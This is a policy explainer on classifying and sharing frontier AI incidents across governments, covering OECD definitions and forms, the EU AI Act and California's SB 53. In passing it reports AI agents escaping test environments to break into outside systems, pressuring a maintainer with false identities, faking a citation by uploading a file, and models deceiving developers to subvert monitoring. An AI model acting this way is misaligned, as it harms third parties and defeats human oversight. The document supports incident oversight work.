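# A common classification and sharing channel for frontier AI incidents

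## What is a frontier AI incident, and why would one government tell another about it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies in the United States and China build the most powerful ones, and people all over the world use them, increasingly as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, operating websites and other software with little human supervision. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. In 2026 several broke out of their developers' test environments and entered the computer systems of outside organisations, including an Australian government portal. The Australian government learned of that intrusion from the developer nearly three months after it happened.

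Some governments now require developers to report the most serious frontier AI incidents to a public authority, and some have begun to discuss warning one another. Both depend on some agreement about what counts as a reportable incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators, researchers and public databases still define, classify and report incidents inconsistently.

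### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Most official definitions are based on harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. For example, an AI system that accidentally deletes all of a company's code, a case Wei and Heim mention, has caused an incident. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. Suppose a developer tests an agent on a machine that its staff wrongly believe is offline. There is only a hazard until the agent uses the internet connection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts a case in which Anthropic's agents did use such a connection, after a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation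 partner.

A near miss is an event that only chance or a late intervention kept from causing harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, the institute identified unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs and found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often products on the market fail.

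Definitions of an incident differ on whether that refusal counts. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harmful events as incidents, and treat hazards as the conditions that precede them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, also includes "near harm" events. Under the OECD's definition, the refusal was not an incident because nobody was harmed. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. It defines "control incidents" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, whether or not harm follows. By that definition, the British episode was probably a full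 incident. The agencies exclude actions that an adversary induced, for instance by planting hidden instructions in text that the agent reads.

### From the developer to a foreign government

For a report to reach a foreign government through official channels, the developer must first notice the event and tell an authority in its own country. That authority must then decide what kind of event it was and how serious it was before telling its counterpart abroad. The comparative assessment *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate entries for an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, and formal arrangements for passing information on. A jurisdiction can satisfy the last entry by notifying the public, even if it tells no other government.

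AI incidents can go unnoticed for weeks. According to the dates in Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian portal, which serves statistics on the Medicare health scheme. TechRadar gives 72 days for the discovery of a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia. Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sometimes someone outside the developer notices first. The research firm Transluce reported failed attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian and a US government website, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), a Hungarian news item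 that draws on Reuters. The methods resembled ones that observers had earlier attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to the company, and a duty on "the developer" has little effect until someone knows which developer it was.

A developer that discovers an incident may have no duty to report it to anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, which leaves the matter largely to a few states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, impose no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. A company can also directly notify the foreign government whose system its agent has entered. OpenAI did this with Australia, emailing a public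 mailbox 30 days after it discovered the incident. Direct notice bypasses the developer's home authority, so the foreign government hears of the event before any official assessment of it.

Classification can fail because officials disagree about what their own law covers. Four members of the European Parliament, including a lead negotiator of the EU's AI Act, say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", which is where most of the 2026 breakouts happened. A spokesman for the European Commission replied, in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Two authorities that read the law this differently would classify the same event differently, or not classify it at all.

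The last step has the weakest legal basis. Every reporting duty that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined covers only what one actor controls. A provider reports on its own model, and a public body reports on itself. None of the duties requires anyone to combine reports from several providers or compare them across models. Even within one country, an authority can therefore receive every report it is legally entitled to and still miss a pattern across several companies.

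### Taxonomy, form, alert and registry

Proposals for "incident sharing" often combine activities that have different purposes and happen at different speeds. Slides by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, for a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish three of them. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority within a fixed period after the event, and incident response is containment in real time. For governments that want to inform one another, the four products that matter are a taxonomy, a report form, an urgent alert and a shared registry.

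A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories and severity levels that helps two offices give the same event the same label. It can take months or years to negotiate, but it must exist before the emergency and should rarely change after that. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy built around the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other", while constant revision would prevent comparison with older records. They also note that some taxonomies sort events by cause and others by harm, and that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. They are fairly relaxed about these differences and think conflicting legal definitions do more damage, because a legal definition determines who must report what. If they are right, governments could attach common labels to the reports they exchange without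 first rewriting their reporting laws, though the labels would not help with incidents that those laws never brought to an authority's attention.

The form is the list of fields that the reporter fills in, and it is used to investigate and compare incidents. Reporters can reasonably take days to file a first version and add to it later. The European Commission's template works this way. The developer first gives the start, end and detection dates and a likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework and one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call for more causal detail at the outset, which makes the records richer but the first reports slower or more speculative. The Frontier Model Forum advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and that advice applies most strongly to the form.

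It has much less force against an alert, which is useful because it goes out before the analysis is complete. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could afterwards require other developers to strengthen their security. The need for speed is clearest in a loss of control, which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They warn that disruption could spread across infrastructure networks. An alert can be wrong, so a government that receives one has to accept that the sender may withdraw it the next day. Sending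 a short alert first and a full report later would also help address a complaint that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, that some governments want a deep analysis before anyone contacts them while others want to know at once.

A registry accumulates incident reports so that analysts can look for recurring faults, and a delay of some weeks does little harm. Public registries exist, but their information is limited. The OECD's incident monitor collects press reports, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. Wei and Heim find that the independent databases lack the backing of industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn from incidents; most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.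 They contrast these databases with a US directory of dam failures and other dam incidents, which draws on several federal programmes, professional bodies and engineers.

Running all of this through one office has a drawback. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found few that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. A company that fears a fine will not volunteer its near misses to the agency that imposes fines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) nevertheless favours a single dedicated organisation, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that companies in other sectors have set up. Within that organisation, the taxonomy, the dataset and anonymised sharing would be separate tasks. Such a centre would be a professional institution with members, and could leave penalties to the regulators.

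### The case for telling other governments

A company can build a model in one country and run it on servers in a second, and the model can do harm in a third. One government then has legal power over the developer, while another has the damaged system. The developer that hosts an agent holds the record of its steps, as a security executive writing in TechRadar observes, but the target's owner holds the logs of what happened to the target, and neither record is enough to explain the event. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said in The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026) that Singapore and other countries had asked the large developers to notify them in real time because the companies are the ones that know what happened.

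The other main argument is that faults recur. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported intrusions by their own systems. The executive in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that the four companies published between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. His company sells security services, so the tally deserves some caution, but it is not in dispute that all four developers reported such actions. A government that learns how an agent escaped at one company can ask the developers under its jurisdiction whether they have the same gap.

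It is uncertain how much an official channel would have added in this case. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion during a review of old records that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and a public disclosure prompted the other companies' admissions. The argument for a channel between governments is stronger for information a developer would rather not publish, such as near misses and weaknesses that an attacker could still exploit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defenders of allied countries should not have to rely on "voluntary disclosure by a single firm", and recommends reporting regimes, secure channels and liability protection for developers that come forward.

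### Whether existing routes suffice

Information about incidents already crosses borders by other means, so a new channel has to offer something they lack. The most direct is disclosure by the company, which reaches the victim without going through two governments. OpenAI has briefed Canadian officials on the attempts that Transluce reported, and has promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred. But it gave no deadline, and it decides for itself when it is confident. Google, according to Fischer and Presta, waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Written policies offer little more certainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to "aim to share relevant information" with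 governments and marks it down as vague. A company also has no obvious reason to write to a government whose systems it never touched, and a near miss may leave no victim to notify.

Cybersecurity response teams have standing contacts in other countries and people on call, which company disclosure lacks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building on such strengths. These teams can handle much of the problem, because a server that an AI agent breaks into is compromised whatever the agent's motive. But their procedures assume that a computer system is the target of an attack, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The US agencies give examples that involve no intrusion, such as an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves physical equipment without permission. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response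 Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a separate part for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also judges that existing frameworks do not adequately address uncontrollable abnormal behaviour or decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Response teams could eventually pass on reports of such incidents, once they have categories for them.

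Diplomatic contact suits a small number of very grave warnings. When the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, the US trade representative compared it to the Cold War "red phone" between Washington and Moscow, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Such a line can convey urgency and intent between governments that distrust each other, but it is poorly suited to routine technical reports, and each government can share only what it has learned at home. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that this last limit is the more pressing problem, because the leading American and Chinese developers do not currently supply the information that either government would need to send.

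## What has the OECD built for reporting AI incidents?

The OECD has worked on three of the four products governments would need to inform one another: a set of definitions with severity levels, a report form, and a registry it compiles from the news. None of them works as an urgent alert. The definitions and form come from an expert group that the OECD formally set up in January 2023. Its co-chairs have included officials from the European Commission, NIST and the White House, and national delegations discussed the drafts. The resulting papers are not legally binding.

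### How the definitions took shape

The group started from definitions that other fields already used. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed standards and laws in fields including electronic safety systems, road vehicles and data protection. Nearly every definition of an incident began with harm, but fields differed on what counted as harm. The road-vehicle standard counts only physical injury and damage to people's health, while the EU's data protection regulation also counts discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation. The definitions also differed on whether the harm had to have happened.

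An early severity scale ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. The experts later merged near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead has a five-level scale, from negligible to critical, on which an event that almost killed many people is "critical", just like one that did kill them. That scale shows how bad the outcome could have been, but somebody has to judge how close the event came to causing it.

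In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define five terms, including "AI incident", "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster". An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of those rights or laws, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may strain or exceed its ability to cope on its own.

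The other two terms, hazard and serious hazard, describe harm that has not happened. A hazard is serious if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

Perset and Aranda's notes show that the definitions are broader than they first appear. Harm to health includes harm to mental health. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, while disinformation and damage to an individual's reputation fall under human rights. An incident can arise from interactions between several AI systems, including agents, and a series of small incidents can add up to a serious one. Harm can also occur before release. The notes give the example of a developer that may infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary information. The OECD's definition therefore has no exemption for development or testing, which some members of the European Parliament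 believe EU law leaves out.

### Where potential harm becomes actual harm

Because only actual harm makes an event an incident, the label may not reflect how dangerous the event was. An agent deleting a small firm's customer list is an incident, while an agent that an engineer stops seconds before it shuts down a power station is a serious hazard. Perset and Aranda also count risks in a system's design, training and operating context as hazards, so the category includes both flaws that nobody has triggered and attacks that failed only because a stranger noticed them. The word "plausibly" has no probability attached, so two officials could also disagree about whether a given flaw is a hazard.

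An event can also be reclassified from a hazard to an incident some time after it happened. For example, an agent might copy files from an outside server. If the files contain personal data, the copying may violate privacy rights, which would make the event an incident. If they are public statistics and the server is undamaged, the event is probably a hazard. An authority may need weeks to determine which classification applies.

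Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious incident with the one in the EU's AI Act, an earlier draft of which had also covered events that "might have led" to harm. But they leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, because they consider the assessment heavily dependent on context. They list eleven dimensions along which harms vary, such as geographic scale, reversibility and duration, but leave the categories for each to later work. Two governments can therefore adopt the OECD's vocabulary in full and still disagree about whether an event is serious. An official who receives notice of a "serious incident" from abroad would need to know the sender's threshold to learn much more than that the sender considered it serious.

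### The 29 fields of the report form

The definitions were preparation for a reporting form, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) presented in February 2025 in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They drew 88 possible fields from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its incidents monitor. They kept ten fields because at least three of the four sources had them, and added nineteen to cover relevant details the ten left out. They cut technical information the most, keeping three of the fifteen candidate fields about the AI model and one of the ten about data. None of the four sources consists of confidential filings by companies to a regulator, which may be why the form suits public accounts of harm better than inside accounts of a technical failure.

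The table lists all 29 fields by group. An asterisk marks a mandatory field.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title\*; description\*; how the AI system relates to the incident\*; who is submitting the report\*; date of first known occurrence; countries; supporting material\*; name and version of the system; organisations that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity\*; type of harm\*; amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
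| People and planet | Who suffered the effects; impact on human rights; relevant OECD AI principles |
| Economic context | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | Link to the training data |
| AI model | Link to the model itself; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | Task of the system; its highest level of autonomy |
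| Other information | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The seven mandatory fields all belong to the first two groups. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. This suits a form that anyone may fill in, including a victim who doesn't know which company made the software. It is a weakness when one government informs another, because a report can fill every mandatory field without identifying the model or its maker. Perset and colleagues allow a body that builds its own version of the form to make more fields mandatory.

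Many of the answers come from fixed lists, which makes reports easier to compare. For severity, the options are the five terms from 2024 and "other". For autonomy, they range from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human in the loop. The mandatory question about how the system relates to the incident has six options, and submitters may tick several. Three describe direct involvement: direct cause (a self-driving car misreads road signs and crashes), contributing factor (a traffic system worsens congestion during an emergency) and failure to act (a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions). The other three are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error (by a developer, operator or user) and failure to comply with the law. No option specifically covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, and different submitters might reasonably put it under direct cause,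 developer error or "other".

Whoever fills in the form also chooses the severity. This merges the report with the official classification, two steps that governments need to keep apart. An employee of the developer, a victim and a regulator could each submit a form about the same event and choose different severity levels. An authority that used the form would have to make its own assessment before telling a foreign counterpart anything, and the form has no separate field for that assessment.

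National law would have to supply nearly all the rules that make filing the form mandatory. Perset and colleagues set no deadline and don't say who must file, and a country can build either a voluntary or a mandatory scheme on the same fields. The form complements existing national schemes rather than replacing them, and laws on privacy, intellectual property and security still limit what anyone may share. The paper gives no guidance on containing an incident or preventing another. Perset and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want additional guidelines for people with privileged access, who could supply information on causes and mitigations. A developer's own engineers, for example, would have such access.

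The OECD justifies its reporting form partly on the grounds that countries can avoid an expensive realignment later if they agree on the fields before they set up reporting schemes. The argument is sound, but the European Parliament had already adopted the AI Act, with its own definition of a serious incident, nearly a year before the form appeared.

### The form applied to a deepfake fraud

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the form with a fraud. A woman came to believe that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt, because the people writing to her sent deepfake videos and AI-generated images of him. They asked for small sums at first and then for larger ones, until she had handed over 830,000 euros. Someone who knew only that account might fill in the main fields like this:

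| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title\* | Romance fraud using deepfakes of a film star |
| Description\* | Fraudsters posed as Brad Pitt with AI-generated videos and images and persuaded a woman to send them money |
| Relation of the AI system to the incident\* | Intentional misuse |
| Submitter\* | Name and affiliation; "partial or substantial knowledge of the incident" |
| Date and country | Blank; the account gives no exact date and does not name the country |
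| Supporting material\* | Link to the OECD's account |
| AI system and its developer | Unknown |
| Severity\* | Incident, or possibly serious incident |
| Type of harm\* | Economic; psychological |
| Amount of harm | 830,000 euros; one person |
| Who suffered the effects | A consumer |
| Task of the system | Content generation |
| Actions taken | Remediation: authorities are trying to recover the money |

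The submitter can answer every mandatory question, and an analyst could usefully count the incident alongside other deepfake frauds. But nothing in the report indicates which tool produced the videos, so an authority that received it would not know which developer to contact.

The severity entry is a matter of opinion because "serious harm to property" has no amount attached. Losing 830,000 euros would ruin most people, but one country might set the threshold at a sum that another would consider trivial. Severity is also hard to judge when small incidents accumulate. The OECD notes that France alone recorded more than 130,000 online scams in 2023. If AI played a part in even a modest share of them, those scams might together amount to a serious incident under Perset and Aranda's note on small incidents, but neither the definitions nor the form specifies who should add them up.

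### A registry that depends on journalists

The OECD's registry, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draws on news coverage instead of submitted forms. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the procedure the monitor has used since November 2024. The news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor retrieves events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 of them daily. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

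The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. If an event starts out as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, the monitor relabels it a hazard. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, the summary and entries such as country, type of harm, severity and affected groups, using criteria from the report form. Finally, to catch duplicates, software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

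The methodology page gives the daily output as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 a month in 2025, or about 11 a day, which fits the lower figure.

This is an inexpensive way to monitor the world's press, and the OECD is open about its limits. The OECD does not verify the articles, so the severity labels, which a language model assigns, rest on unverified press accounts. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This is a drawback for frontier incidents, whose details can emerge over months. The Australian portal intrusion could easily produce separate records for the first disclosure, the government's response and perhaps the review that followed.

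A press-based registry misses events that no journalist knows about. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents that it had not previously reported. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, describes one from October 2025, in which a model under test could not find the public data it was supposed to cite. The model uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. A press-based registry could hardly have recorded this incident during the eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

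Trends in the data are also hard to interpret. The OECD describes the increase in incidents as exponential. In a conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the monitor's developers report that the number of reported incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. The rise may therefore partly reflect the growing volume of news about AI. Harm could still be rising, because wider use of AI would increase both incidents and news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore describes its subject as media coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes.

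Marko Grobelnik, a co-chair of the expert group, said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that people need to know why an accident happened, and that "at this moment, we don't have any notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026). News reports seldom explain the cause. A reporter can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but only the developer can examine the training data or the safeguards that should have stopped it.

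Wider use of the report form would help somewhat, because its mandatory question about the system's role in the incident would separate malfunctions from misuse. But a label such as "direct cause" does not explain what went wrong inside the system. The fields that come closest, on the training data and the model, are optional and allow only short answers. The field for steps to reproduce the incident is also optional. A government that wanted to know whether its own developers' models had the same fault would have to ask for more information.

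### The Hiroshima framework covers practices

The OECD also runs a scheme with a similar name, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. It began in February 2025, the month the incident form appeared, and is also voluntary. But organisations use it to describe their own practices, which readers can compare with an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD based its preliminary findings on submissions from 20 organisations.

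A company could use the Hiroshima framework to explain how it tests its models and whom it would notify after a failure, without reporting any specific failure, which is the purpose of the incident form. A foreign government might still use the Hiroshima submissions as background, for instance to check whether a developer followed the procedure it had described. Perset and colleagues recommended studying how the two schemes fit together, hoping this would encourage more countries and organisations to use the incident form.

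The Hiroshima scheme is now in its second version. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* began a series of analyses of the new submissions, and its sequel, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how organisations govern AI agents. That subject is clearly relevant to the breakouts of 2026, but the submissions are still organisations' own accounts of how they manage risk.

### What has followed since 2025

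Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to try out the incident form, and planned to test it themselves by opening the monitor to outside submissions. The monitor now applies some of the form's criteria to news stories. The OECD first announced open submissions in the 2023 stocktaking, but its methodology page still described the process as "currently being developed" in both September 2025 and December 2026. The OECD also promised in 2023 to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to the news reports, but the page still listed these as next steps. They would be valuable because courts and regulators can compel evidence that journalists cannot.

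That page still uses the definitions of May 2024. It mentions no national pilot and no country that has adopted the form, but a page about monitoring the news probably wouldn't. The clearest link to mandatory reporting is still the OECD's initial decision to align its definition of a serious incident with the EU's. The OECD was following the law, so this is not evidence that any regulator has adopted the 29 fields.

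The form does not seem to have become a common reference point. Elham Tabassi co-chaired the expert group while it drafted the definitions and the form. At the New Delhi summit, a year after the form appeared, she was still calling for standardised definitions and reporting frameworks, and she argued that well-designed flexible standards could serve several regulatory regimes at once. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own disclosure framework and said that no industry-wide framework had explicit standards for how developers should disclose misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its framework as a first step, but its claim is consistent with the OECD's form, which has fields for describing an event but no rule about which events a developer must disclose.

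OpenAI's framework starts from unintended behaviour, whereas the OECD's definitions start from harm. OpenAI would treat its model's uploading of a file to cheat on a test as reportable behaviour, but under the OECD's definitions the upload would be a hazard at most, unless someone could show that it had caused harm. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told The Straits Times in October 2026 that AI needs reporting norms like those for software vulnerabilities, and that his company supports working towards international standards.

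Governments are also starting to draft their own rules. In November 2026 Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the portal intrusion, including one to consider mandatory notification within set periods. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the duty could cover improper model behaviour and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. If Australia proceeds, it could take its basic fields from the OECD's form and make the date, system and developer mandatory, but it would have to set its own threshold for when a company must report.

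## How do the EU, California and New York define a reportable incident?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require developers by law to report certain AI incidents to a public authority. The three states' definitions are almost identical in wording, and their laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report. The EU's definition covers many smaller harms that the states leave out, including breaches of people's rights, but it omits the one kind of event that the states make reportable before anybody is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that each of the EU, California and New York laws defines only the category that triggers its own reporting duty, and not the word "incident" itself.

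### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

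The outcome must already have happened, so the definition excludes near misses. The causal link can be indirect, however. If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and a patient dies after a doctor relies on the result, the system has indirectly led to the death, even though the doctor made the decision.

Some of the thresholds are low. One death is enough, and a breach of fundamental rights obligations counts even if it affects only one person and isn't serious. On that wording, a recruitment system that unlawfully screens out one applicant because of her ethnic origin has caused a serious incident. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, with examples and a reporting template, and said it was seeking alignment with the OECD's reporting framework. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, the draft clarifies the conditions for a serious incident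 and how the duty to report one interacts with reporting duties under other EU laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) gives 7 November 2025 as the end of the consultation on the draft.

### Two European duties with different recipients

The EU AI Act attaches two separate reporting duties to this definition. One, in *Article 73*, covers providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure, whether or not it contains a frontier model. The provider reports to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also polices unsafe products. After becoming aware of an incident, the provider has at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

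Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 55 sets no number of days.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the numbers. It is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. In Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, the deadline for a first report depends on the outcome:

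- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises the rest of the commitment. After the first report, a signatory sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also look for incidents beyond their own logs by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies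 a clear way to report. A model usually does harm through a product that someone else has built on it, so the model's developer may have no other way to find out.

The five-day category fits frontier models best, but it has no exact counterpart in Article 3(49). The Act does not settle whether stolen weights are a serious incident before somebody uses them to do damage. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that they are not, and a regulator could reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property.

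*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the split between the two duties because reports reach different parts of the EU system and nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. However, Article 73 also requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents, so both kinds of report can reach the same institution. Its staff would still have to notice that a national report about a product and an AI Office report about a model concern the same fault.

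### Which EU duties apply after the Omnibus

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. Days before that date, an amending law, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

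Regular reporting under Article 73 will probably not begin before December 2027. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and a provider can hardly owe a report on such a system before the rules that classify it as high-risk apply. This is true even if Article 73's own start date has not moved, which someone could argue because the article is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems.

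Article 55 has applied to frontier developers since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU duty now in force is the one for which the Act sets no fixed reporting deadlines, so a developer that has not signed the Code can dispute how much delay is "undue".

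### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the European threshold, and it includes the computing power that later fine-tuning uses. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

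1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and harm results.
3. **Loss of control.** A frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
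4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation that is meant to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

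Two of the four kinds, compromised weights and loss of control, are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report under the weights category until someone was hurt. By then, the most useful time for a warning would have passed.

Property damage above $1 billion counts as catastrophic harm even if nobody is hurt, and "property" includes intangible property. It is less clear how much harm must have occurred before an incident is reportable. The definition of the incident refers only to "harm", without repeating the figures. The obvious reading is still that the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, since otherwise the catastrophe has not materialised. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report an attempted bioweapon attack that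 injured three people, though a cautious one might report it anyway.

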